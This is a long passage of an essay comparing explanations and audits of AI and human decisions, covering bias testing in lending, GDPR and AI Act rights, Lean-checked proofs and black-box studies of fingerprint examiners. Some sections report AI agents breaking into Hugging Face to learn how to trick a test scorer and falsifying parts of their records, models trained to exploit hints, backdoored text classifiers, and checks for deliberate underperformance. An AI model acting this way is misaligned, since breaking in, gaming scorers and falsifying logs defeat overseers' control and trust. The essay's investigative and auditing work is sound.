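x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

An explanation program might show that a network would have classified a picture as a dog if the second pixel had been blue. This does not correspond to any ordinary belief about dogs. It could also be true of one picture and false of the next, so it would not help anyone predict what the network will do. According to Dennett, an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals has to make behaviour predictable, so no such explanation exists here and only a design-level account remains.

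If this is right, the first premise is false for such systems by Zerilli and colleagues' own test, because these systems cannot give the kind of reasons that people give. It is less clear how many real systems this covers. Researchers can now describe some of what language models compute, and a loan program that uses income and missed payments is far easier to describe than a pixel formula. A design-level account of a true black box may also satisfy nobody, since the formula above is completely explicit and still contains nothing useful about dogs.

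### Familiar and unfamiliar mistakes

Hill accepts the first premise for the sake of argument but disputes the second. He argues that we tolerate opaque human judgement because we know roughly what it can lead to. Human minds evolved slowly in similar environments and work in similar ways, while AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and pursue whatever goals their developers set. As an extreme example, Hill cites some researchers' fear that an AI system with a badly chosen goal might turn the universe into paper clips. We can be sure that a judge would not do this, even if we know little about how her brain works.

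Buijsman (2026) mentions in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, and cars slowed down in the middle of the highway. Nobody asks a human driver to explain how she tells the moon from a traffic light, because we can safely assume that she can.

Zerilli and colleagues say that bias is no reason to single out AI, because people are biased too, and biased training data should be easier to correct than a lifetime of prejudice. Hill replies that AI may discriminate in ways that no person would think of and that are harder to detect than human bias. Knowing that people are also unfair would not help anyone find these new forms of discrimination.

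Human judgement is less uniform than Hill suggests. The Irish general practitioners, for example, gave the same symptoms very different weights. A classifier whose parameters stay fixed is also more stable than any doctor, and engineers can test it on a million pictures before anyone relies on it. One could therefore also reply to Hill that unfamiliar mistakes call for more testing, but not necessarily more transparency. Road tests could have revealed the problem with the moon, but only if testers had thought to include the moon, and inspecting the software might have given them the idea.

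Hill denies that his position is a double standard. He says he would not trust a new kind of human with decisions either, if they changed as fast as AI and might be as indifferent to other people's welfare.

### Scale, shared mistakes and accountability

A single program can decide the cases of millions of people, whereas a loan officer sees perhaps a few hundred a year. Zerilli and colleagues reply that some people have just as much reach. A supreme court's ruling binds a whole country, and a leader who sends an army to war affects every soldier and their families. They think the standard of transparency should depend on what is at stake rather than on who or what decides. This is a good reply, but the critics would still get most of what they want in practice. Under this rule, a program that scores five million loan applications should face much stricter demands than one loan officer, and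 so should a person with the same reach as the program.

Scale also matters because copies of a program make the same mistakes. If three dermatologists each miss 10% of melanomas and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss the same melanoma is 0.1%. Three copies of a classifier that also misses 10% will all miss the same ones, so the patient gains nothing from a second or third opinion. Dermatologists' mistakes are related to some extent, because they learned from similar textbooks and find the same moles difficult. Hospitals could also reduce the problem by buying different classifiers, without understanding any of them. But when thousands of hospitals share one classifier, they can all benefit from a single investigation, and one correction can repair every copy. Investigating a single dermatologist could not achieve as much, so it makes sense to spend more on understanding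 the classifier.

Critics also point out that nobody can fine, disgrace or imprison a program. Zerilli and colleagues answer that people need such threats because their motives can lead them astray, and that machines have no such motives. But training gives models something much like incentives, and the models that Anthropic rewarded for exploiting hints learned to exploit them. The companies that build and sell AI systems also have ordinary human motives, such as saving money on tests. A court cannot judge whether a developer was careless without learning something about how the system works or how the developer tested it.

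Human decisions are also subject to appeals, committees and professional rules, which may correct individuals' mistakes. Peters attributes this objection to Maclure. Zerilli and colleagues doubt that groups are so effective. They cite an experiment in which people were more willing to let someone jump a photocopier queue when the person added the empty reason "because I have to make copies", though they admit that a queue is different from a court of appeal. In any case, a hospital committee can review a program's decisions just as it can review a doctor's.

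Someone who works with a program must also decide when to overrule it, a problem that an expert working alone does not have. Buijsman describes an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Those without help were right 55.5% of the time. Those who could revise their answers after seeing the output of a program with 86% accuracy were right 53.9% of the time, because they usually stuck to their first answer when the program disagreed. Explanations might help people tell when to defer to the program, though Buijsman concedes that those now available usually fall short. He proposes that people who make high-stakes decisions should be able to explain them without referring to the AI that helped, which would put doctors under the same obligation whether or not they used AI.

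### Planning a life around other people's decisions

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, imagines a program called GOV-1 that selects candidates for all government jobs using a questionnaire. It is fair, no other method chooses better candidates, and anyone it rejects can ask for a human to reconsider. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers. A student who wants a government job cannot tell whether to work for higher grades, go abroad on an exchange or keep her role in the student union. She also cannot sensibly weigh her career against starting a family or learning the sitar. GOV-1 undermines her autonomy, which here means her ability to shape her life according to her own goals.

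The example is useful because the usual complaints about accuracy, bias and accountability don't apply to GOV-1. Vaassen calls a system opaque to a person to the extent that the person cannot grasp what causes its results. A factor is a cause if changing only that factor would change the result or its probability, so a student who does not know the causes cannot tell what to change.

The applicant needs to know which differences between applicants reliably affect the result, and researchers can often discover this by comparing inputs and outputs. She does not need to see inside the network, and learning that her application had activated node 64879508 would not help her. Explanations that cite beliefs and goals may leave out some of the differences that matter. For example, a hiring committee may mark down people with foreign-sounding names although none of its members believes that it should.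 An applicant with such a name would not learn this from the members' sincere reasons. This counts against Zerilli and colleagues' view that such reasons are generally enough.

The same example shows that the autonomy argument applies to people as well as to AI. A committee that keeps its criteria secret harms the student just as GOV-1 does, so the argument raises the standard for both. Vaassen says explicitly that it needs no double standard. In a related argument, Grant and colleagues (2023) claim in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe consideration to the people they decide about, and that automated systems sometimes lead them to violate this duty, which counts against using opaque systems.

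One reply is that people who know the criteria will game them, for instance by joining the student union only to put it on their application. London, whom Buijsman discusses, gives another reply. He argues that doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work, and that choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to explain would harm patients whose diseases it missed. This is persuasive for diagnosis, because patients cannot change a mole by planning ahead and mostly want the right answer. It is less persuasive for jobs, loans and university places, where people spend years preparing for a decision.

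### Why people ask more of algorithms

In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people apply different standards to algorithms and human experts, and why. In each of three experiments, about 200 people rated how far a decision-maker should have to explain a decision, on a scale from 1 to 7. Half read about a human expert and half about an algorithm. For assessing a car thief's risk of reoffending, the average rating was 5.79 for an algorithm and 5.17 for a judge. The averages for algorithms and experts were 5.66 and 4.73 for screening job applicants, and 5.77 and 5.43 for diagnosing disease from scans. People wanted more explanation from algorithms, but they also wanted a good deal from experts.

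The researchers suspected that people think they understand experts better than they do. In further experiments, participants rated their understanding of how an expert or an algorithm makes a certain decision, tried to explain the process step by step, and then rated their understanding again. Ratings usually fall after this exercise, and the size of the drop indicates how much people had overestimated their understanding.

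Two of these experiments, with 400 participants each, also tested what causes the overestimate. In one, about parole, some participants first read that ordinary people are good at judging whether a prisoner will reoffend, and others that they are very bad at it. In the other, about diagnosing arthritis from scans, some participants first wrote about how they differ from a radiologist or an algorithm. The table gives the average ratings of understanding, on the same scale of 1 to 7.

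| Decision and preparation | Expert, before | Expert, after | Algorithm, before | Algorithm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parole, described as easy to judge | 4.64 | 3.26 | 3.96 | 3.23 |
| Parole, described as hard to judge | 3.76 | 3.29 | 3.99 | 3.08 |
| Scans, no preparation | 4.17 | 3.11 | 3.23 | 2.72 |
| Scans, after listing differences | 3.25 | 2.89 | 3.51 | 2.86 |

In the first and third rows, people first claimed to understand the expert better than the algorithm, but the gap largely disappeared after they tried to explain the process. In the other two rows, the expert had no significant advantage to begin with. Bonezzi and colleagues conclude that people project their own way of deciding onto other people more than onto algorithms. People project less when they think the task is hard or have just considered how little they resemble a radiologist.

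A fourth experiment, with 300 people, linked this to trust. Participants imagined failing a video interview. They trusted a recruiter's decision more than an algorithm's (4.05 against 2.88), and their greater sense of understanding the recruiter accounted statistically for a little over a third of the difference. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) reports five experiments, with 2,699 people, that showed a similar illusion about doctors, which made people more reluctant to use medical AI.

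All these ratings measure how well people think they understand a decision. Nobody checked whether participants could predict what a judge or an algorithm would do. People may be able to predict a judge quite well from their own reactions, even if they cannot list the steps she follows, and Hill would say this familiarity has some value.

The experiments help explain why people demand transparent AI, but a demand can be justified even if people make it for poor reasons. A patient who asks for a second opinion only because he dislikes his doctor's accent may still be right that a serious diagnosis needs one. Whether an algorithm's decisions should be explained depends on factors such as its reach, its likely mistakes and the plans of the people it affects, which the experiments did not examine. The experiments do undermine the argument that algorithms need to be explained because we already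 understand how judges think. But someone who gives up that belief could respond either by demanding less transparency from algorithms or by demanding more from judges.

Bonezzi and colleagues argue that holding opaque algorithms to higher standards than less accurate people may harm society. The journalist Emma Young (2022) notes in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms* that this argument depends on the algorithms being more accurate, and that evidence of that would probably do more to win over a sceptical public.

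Offering explanations can also create an illusion of understanding. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak, in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that people felt they understood an algorithm better when they believed an explanation was available, even if they never read it. This could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason.

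## Auditing a decision when only the result and a stated reason are visible

A nightclub doorman turns a man away because of his skin colour, which is illegal. When the man asks why, the doorman says the club does not admit people in white shoes. The man is wearing white shoes, so he cannot tell whether that is the real reason. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares this to automated decisions made by a program running on a company's own servers. An applicant sees only the decision and an explanation from a company that may have something to hide.

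Le Merrer and Trédan set three conditions for a dishonest explanation. It must be true of the applicant, lead to the decision the applicant received, and mention nothing forbidden. They proved that a company can always meet all three.

### A lawful rule for every refusal

Suppose a bank's program approves every citizen who applies for a loan, but approves foreigners only if they have a permanent job. The law forbids the bank to consider nationality. The program refuses a foreign woman who has a temporary job, and she asks why. A second program copies the real rule, deletes the question about nationality and keeps only the branch that applied to her. This leaves "refuse applicants with temporary jobs", which the bank sends her as the reason. Le Merrer and Trédan give an algorithm that produces such a reason for any program built as a series of yes/no questions.

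The stated reason, that she has a temporary job, is partly faithful, since she would have got the loan with a permanent one. But it leaves out that a citizen with a temporary job would also have got the loan.

A bank that refuses an applicant for an unlawful reason can always give a false but lawful one, because some lawful rule would also have refused her. If the only facts the bank may lawfully consider are whether applicants have a permanent job and whether they have missed payments, there are four kinds of applicant. A lawful rule approves or refuses each kind, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Eight of them refuse an applicant with a temporary job and no missed payments. The share is half however many lawful facts there are, because every rule that refuses her has an opposite that reverses all its decisions and so approves her. A single refusal therefore cannot prove that the bank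 broke the law, and neither can a stated reason taken from one of those eight rules.

The proof shows that a liar can always give an acceptable reason, but not every liar does. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) examines language models that sort texts into categories and explain each choice. Attackers had tampered with the models' training to make them mislabel certain texts. The paper reports that the explanations for these wrong labels often did not fit the text, which an auditor could notice from a single answer. This signal weakened when the attackers disguised the explanations as well. The paper concludes that explanations are "useful traces, not certificates".

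### Testing in pairs

The refused woman would have much better evidence if she found a citizen with a temporary job and no missed payments who got the loan, because none of the 16 lawful rules can approve one and refuse the other. Campaigners test nightclubs in the same way, by sending people who differ only in skin colour.

Le Merrer and Trédan proved that any rule that uses a forbidden fact must treat at least one pair of people who differ only in that fact differently, and that a rule that ignores the fact never will. Testing every possible pair would therefore always show whether a rule uses the fact. The proof assumes that the two people match on every lawful fact and that the program always gives the same answer to the same file. When auditing a loan officer, or a language model that picks its words partly at random, a tester should also submit identical files to see how often the decision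 changes by chance.

Nobody can test every pair when a file contains dozens of facts, so Le Merrer and Trédan measured how often a tester would succeed by luck. They trained 30 small neural networks to predict credit risk from 24 facts about each of 1,000 German bank customers, and treated four of those facts as forbidden. For 50 customers, they replaced one or all of the four forbidden facts with another customer's and checked whether the decision changed.

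If a share p of pairs reveals a difference, the chance that n random pairs reveal at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The last column of the table uses this formula to give the number of pairs needed for a 99% chance.

| Facts changed | Pairs with different decisions | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,704 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 |
| Being a foreigner | 2.27% | 201 |
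| All four | 4.25% | 107 |

(Le Merrer and Trédan's own figures run from 160 to 2,555 pairs. They describe these as giving 99% confidence, but they correspond to 99.9%.)

Nobody had designed these networks to discriminate, and a bank that discriminates heavily is much easier to catch. US employment regulators use a rule of thumb that a selection process is suspect if one group succeeds less than 80% as often as another. Suppose a bank is right at this limit, approving 50% of applicants when their files list them as citizens and 40% when the same files list them as foreigners. If everyone it approves as a foreigner would also be approved as a citizen, the decisions differ in 10% of pairs, and testing 44 pairs gives a 99% chance of finding at least one difference. Rare discrimination is harder to find but can still affect many people. At a rate of 0.27%, changing the sex and marital status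 of a million applicants would change about 2,700 decisions.

A real tester faces further obstacles. The company can limit queries or block anyone who sends too many, and it may recognise invented profiles. The tester may not know which facts to keep the same. Le Merrer and Trédan cite a count of up to 893 facts per user in Facebook's ad-targeting system.

### Pooling explanations

Applicants who cannot send test cases could compare the decisions and explanations they have already received. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines how many cases they would need. An explanation such as "for people like you, a temporary job leads to refusal" covers a neighbourhood of similar applicants, so checking it requires decisions about other people in that neighbourhood. If one applicant in 10,000 belongs to it, a pool of 10,000 applicants will include only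 about one such person.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that the number of cases needed for an audit grows roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest neighbourhood, the set of cases an explanation covers. Neighbourhoods can shrink very quickly as the number of facts about each case rises. In an artificial example with 24 facts, one kind of simple explanation is either wrong for at least a sixth of its neighbourhood or covers at most one case in 94 billion. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never guarantee that such explanations are honest, and that only an auditor with more access to the model might.

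This seems too pessimistic about simple loan decisions, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that people can check some explanations when there are few facts. The auditor in their proof also receives cases at random. A tester who can submit her own cases can create a similar applicant by changing one line in a file, instead of waiting for one to turn up.

Checking that an explanation is true may not be enough. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, imagine a lender who tells a woman that she would have got a loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two years longer. This is true, but she would also have got the loan if she had been a man. The lender has promised to give the explanation that changes the fewest facts, which is the second, but gives the first to hide the role of gender.

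The researchers simulated a lender of this kind using a standard set of census data. The lender avoided explanations that mentioned sex, marital status or family relationships, but claimed that it simply preferred those requiring the fewest changes. An auditor with access to the lender's code checked ten cases and found nothing wrong. In eight of the first 100 cases, the lender had passed over a better explanation.

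A lender can also look at all the possible explanations, pick the one it prefers, and then announce a standard that favours it. Even an auditor with the full code cannot see which explanations the lender tried and left out. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend standard, reproducible procedures rather than relying on auditors to catch selective explanations afterwards. But an auditor who can query the model does not have to depend on the explanation the lender chose. She can change "female" to "male" in an application and see whether the decision changes.

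### Records made at the time

Paired tests can show which facts affect a decision, but they are less suited to finding out what someone was trying to do on one past occasion or who helped them. Records made during the work can be better evidence of both.

OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gave their motive as stealing the solutions to the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by METR, concluded instead that the agents seemed mainly to want to know how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Either motive could lead an agent to search Hugging Face for material about the test, so the break-in alone does not show which one it had.

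Wijk and colleagues relied on the agents' raw reasoning traces and on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. Many agents had concluded that their tasks were impossible. They had worked out how to generate the expected answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. These agents had little reason to steal answers, so the motive in the traces, learning about the scorer, fits their situation. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary that this was the most common reason in the traces, and that others included finding solutions to particular tasks and obtaining shared login details.

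This evidence has weaknesses. Reasoning traces can omit what influenced a model, as the experiments with hints showed. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents also falsified parts of the record, so that it showed one command when they had run another. Wijk and colleagues found cases that were small and obvious tests, but could not rule out subtler ones. The agents did not seem to be trying to falsify their reasoning, which makes the traces somewhat more credible than the list of actions.

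The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI also supplied all the records, though it said it had removed nothing from the transcripts. A stronger test of motive would be to run the original agents again, tell half of them that the scorer checks only the answer, and see whether they still attack. The investigators could not do this because they had no access to the main model.

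Reasoning traces can also help show whether a model failed a test because it lacks the ability or because it underperformed on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that a review of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

Records can also show how much credit an AI system deserves for a result. Suppose a company announces that its AI agents have found a new enzyme system by searching DNA databases, and a biologist suspects that people told the agents where to look.

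The enzyme system would be the same either way. A complete, dated log of instructions to the agents would show who narrowed the search and when. It would not rule out that the model had learned something relevant in training, which an outsider could check only with records of the training data.

### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to information about certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person could not easily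 understand them. The court suggested that the agency might explain how far different data would have changed the result.

This is a duty to give a causal account, since a sound reason that played no part in the credit check would not describe what the agency did. But the court suggested the kind of explanation that Hinns and colleagues' lender gave, so a company could choose a true but convenient example. The court's ruling on secrecy offers some protection. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see. The authority may therefore be able to check information that is withheld from the customer.

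Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, points out that the GDPR's protection against automated decisions covers only those that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. She adds that explaining why one person was refused benefits may not reveal bias throughout the system. Where the protection applies, people can also demand human intervention and contest the decision, as Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) explain in *Conceptualising Contestability*. An applicant who was refused a loan may get it after a fair reconsideration without learning what caused the refusal.

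Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes using an AI system's output. It applies to most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring and recruitment, when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Explaining the system's role means saying how its output influenced the decision. But a bank could perhaps describe the "main elements" by giving a justification, such as the applicant's low income, even if the loan officer had just followed the system's score.

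Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that define and govern high-risk systems, until as late as December 2027 for the uses that Article 86 covers. The proposal did not list Article 86 among the postponed rules, but the article depends on the definition of a high-risk system. If a postponement is in force, a company could therefore argue that nobody can rely on the article yet. As of December 2026, this makes *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* the firmer basis for a request about a fully automated decision.

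Judges and officials have a much older duty to give reasons, and a justification usually satisfies it. The judge who disliked the landlord in the deposit dispute met this duty with her correct opinion. Courts rarely allow anyone to question a judge about how she actually reached her decision. In this respect, the GDPR requires more of a credit agency than the law usually requires of a judge.

Courts do examine the actual causes of a decision when someone alleges an unlawful motive. In *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), the US Supreme Court reviewed a murder trial in which prosecutors had removed every eligible black person from the jury. The prosecutors gave acceptable reasons. For example, they said one woman was too young at 34, but they had not objected to eight white candidates under 36. Their notes from the time, which the defence obtained many years later, had the names of black candidates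 highlighted. The court concluded that race had been a substantial motive. The comparison with white candidates was only a rough paired test, because the candidates differed in more than race, but the notes made an innocent explanation much harder to believe.

### What each kind of access can show

An auditor should choose what to ask for based on the question. The table separates results that happen to be available from results for cases the auditor chose, because the second kind can reveal much more.

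| Access | Questions it can answer | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Existing results and stated reasons | Do refusals or errors differ between groups? Does another case contradict the stated reason? | Whether an unrecorded difference explains the gap |
| Results for chosen cases | Does changing one fact change the decision? | The effect of facts that nobody thought to vary |
| Reasoning traces and logs | Who gave instructions? Which sources and how many attempts were there? What aims did the system write down? | Whether the traces are faithful and the logs complete |
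| Weights, activations and training data | Which internal signals affect the result? What could the system have learned from its data? | Which of several matching explanations is right |

More technical access is not always better. An email might quickly show whether somebody had suggested where to look in the enzyme search, but a recording of every activation would be a poor way to find out. An auditor who wants to know whether a bank refuses more foreigners than citizens needs the bank's decisions, not the weights of its program. If she does inspect the weights, she must also check that they belong to the program that made the decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan suggest developing cryptographic methods for such checks, like those that let customers verify that a storage company still has their files.

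Explaining how an AI system came to misbehave takes the most access. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough investigations, the investigators would also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

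Companies will resist giving every auditor so much access. Cofone and Strandburg propose starting with error rates, which a company can disclose without revealing how its system works. If the errors fall much more heavily on one group, or mostly in one direction, the company would have to disclose more unless it could justify the pattern. A bank that wrongly refuses 5% of creditworthy citizens and 15% of creditworthy foreigners would have to justify the gap or disclose more, and a court could order it to give an auditor further details without making them public.

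## When a result can be trusted without knowing how it was reached

At a meeting of mathematicians in 1903, Frank Nelson Cole calculated 2⁶⁷ − 1 on the blackboard and got 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. He then multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287, got the same number, and sat down without having said a word. Cole later told Eric Temple Bell, who tells the story in *Mathematics, Queen and Servant of Science* (1951), that finding the two factors had taken him "three years of Sundays."

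Anyone who can multiply can check Cole's factors, so the audience needed no logs, stated reasons or access to his brain. The factors would be correct however he had found them. Few results are so easy to check. With a diagnosis or a loan decision, people usually have to go by how often the person or system has been right before, or rely on an institution that is accountable for mistakes.

### A proof that a computer can check

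The invariant subspace problem is about rules that move the points of a space. Suppose a rule doubles every horizontal distance on a sheet of paper and triples every vertical one. It moves nearly every point, but points on the horizontal line through the centre stay on that line, so the line is an invariant subspace. In a space with finitely many dimensions and complex numbers as coordinates, every linear rule leaves at least one line in place in this way. Mathematicians spent decades asking whether something similar is true in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind of space that quantum physics uses. They wanted to know whether every rule that stretches distances by no more than some fixed factor has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. ("Closed" means that points inside the subspace cannot converge on a point outside it.)

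In January 2013, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that the answer to the invariant subspace problem was yes. According to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026), other mathematicians found a gap within days, and Gallardo and Cowen withdrew the paper when they could not close it. Ten years later, a 13-page paper also appeared to show that the answer was yes, as Brownlowe (2023) reported in *Has a mathematician solved the 'invariant subspace problem'?*. Experts never confirmed that proof.

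On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, which proves that the answer is no by constructing a rule that has no such subspace. Nobody could have closed the gap in the 2013 proof, because the conclusion of that proof was false.

The paper came with a version in Lean, a programming language for writing formal proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones. The website Go Check Yourself rebuilt Anthropic's proof from its source files and ran it through three separate checkers, which all accepted it. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) also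 describes tests in which the proof should fail. A checker rejected the proof when the site withheld one of the axioms. The proof also stopped working when the site deleted the word "closed" from the theorem, which makes the theorem false.

A computer cannot check whether the theorem in the code is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. The attempt looks right, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 makes it false. Lean would reject any proof of that version, but other mistakes make a theorem easier to prove than the intended one. In October 2026, OpenAI published Lean code with about 290 of its mathematics papers, and for around 38 of them the code never states the paper's main theorem.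 Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor write in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that a certificate shows that a conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the statement means what the reader thinks.

Somebody therefore has to read the Lean statement, though not the whole proof. According to Anthropic's own files, no machine compares that statement with the paper. Go Check Yourself traced every definition in the statement and confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces. This check mattered because Per Enflo and Charles Read had already found similar rules for the more general Banach spaces in the 1980s, so a proof that covered only those more general spaces would have added little.

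### What a correct proof leaves unexplained

Nobody could work out from the proof how Claude found it. A note in the paper gives some of the history, which Matemáticas y sus fronteras summarises. An internal research model reached the proof on 14 November. Nine days earlier, while working on it, the model had read a construction from an OpenAI result on an easier problem. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the argument and helped to improve the writing. This history matters for deciding who deserves credit, but the Lean check doesn't cover it. For an earlier result on the zeta function, Anthropic published Claude's account of how it reached the result in an appendix separate from the paper. Like any stated reason, that account could be plausible without being faithful, and a computer can't check it as it can a proof.

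A proof may also be correct without anyone understanding it. The invariant subspace proof is short enough to read, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea published a step-by-step explanation of it within days. But the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function, is 17 million lines of Lean. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with Claude and released it in November 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that this is probably more Lean than people had ever written. Lean's users took about a day to certify that both the statement and the proof were correct. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), they look forward to work that will help explain its new ideas. Alpöge had tried to produce a readable version, but it passed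 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026).

If an AI system produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians could verify but that didn't show how the system found it, they could use the result in other proofs with confidence, but would have much less to go on in adapting the method to a related problem.

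The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now asks authors to show that they understand their papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* explains that people can now use AI to write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field, and then cannot answer basic questions when they present the work. Every submission for 2027 needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author, visible on screen, explains the results, the main ideas and the difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare their slides but must give the talk themselves. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers do not have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits.

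The video is evidence of what an author understood when it was recorded. It cannot show who had the idea, since someone who spent a month studying a proof that an AI system found might explain it very well. Reviewers also cannot ask questions during a recording, although unanswered questions were one of the committee's main worries. A live interview would test authors better, but the committee has 99 members and expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions.

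### When experience deserves trust

A patient has no simple way to check a dermatologist's diagnosis and may have to rely on the dermatologist's experience. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, examines when experience deserves such trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, and Klein had studied firefighters and nurses who made good decisions at a glance, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that the cues an expert can observe predict what happens next. The expert must also have had long practice in it, with quick and clear feedback.

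Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could recognise dangerous infections before the blood tests came back, though at first they could not say how. Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters fail the first condition, however experienced they are. Kahneman and Klein warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people can feel sure of a judgement whether or not the first condition is met.

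Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. His predictions were accurate because he checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which infected them.

An image classifier gets much more feedback than any dermatologist, because training corrects it after every batch of labelled pictures. Regularity is the harder condition for it to meet, because the patterns in its training pictures must also hold in the clinic that uses it.

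### Testing fingerprint examiners as black boxes

Fingerprint examiners get little feedback from ordinary casework, because courts seldom find out for certain who left a print. Researchers can still measure examiners' accuracy by giving them prints whose source is known. In a study with the FBI, *Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each and recorded their conclusions without investigating how the examiners reached them.

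Five of the examiners made a total of six false matches in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, a rate of about 0.1%. Wrong exclusions were much more common, occurring in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same finger, and 85% of examiners made at least one.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed this study and another from Miami-Dade in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016). It took the view that only black-box tests can establish the validity of methods that depend on an examiner's judgement, and that experience is no substitute. PCAST left out comparisons that the examiners had called inconclusive, because an examiner who declines to answer cannot be wrong. The last column of the table gives the highest error rate reasonably compatible with each result, with 95% confidence.

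| Study | False matches | Conclusive comparisons | Measured rate | Could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | 6 | 3,628 | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Miami-Dade | 42 | 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Miami-Dade, without possible clerical errors | 7 | 960 | 1 in 137 | 1 in 73 |

PCAST concluded that fingerprint comparison is a valid method, but its rate of false matches is substantial and probably higher than many jurors expect. Knowing that rate gives a juror a better reason to believe an examiner than any explanation of ridges and loops could. But the rate is an average for examiners who knew they were being tested. It does not show how accurate a particular examiner is, or how accurate she is with an unusually smudged print.

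The same arithmetic applies to AI. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent test cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A perfect score on 300 cases is therefore compatible with one mistake in every hundred.

### A trial of breast screening

A test on stored cases shows how often a system is right, but a hospital also needs to know what happens to patients when doctors use it. A randomised trial in Sweden measured this for an AI system that helps radiologists read mammograms. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…*

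About 106,000 women took part. For half of them, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Sweden. For the other half, the AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score. Two radiologists read those with the highest score, and one radiologist read the rest.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
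| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

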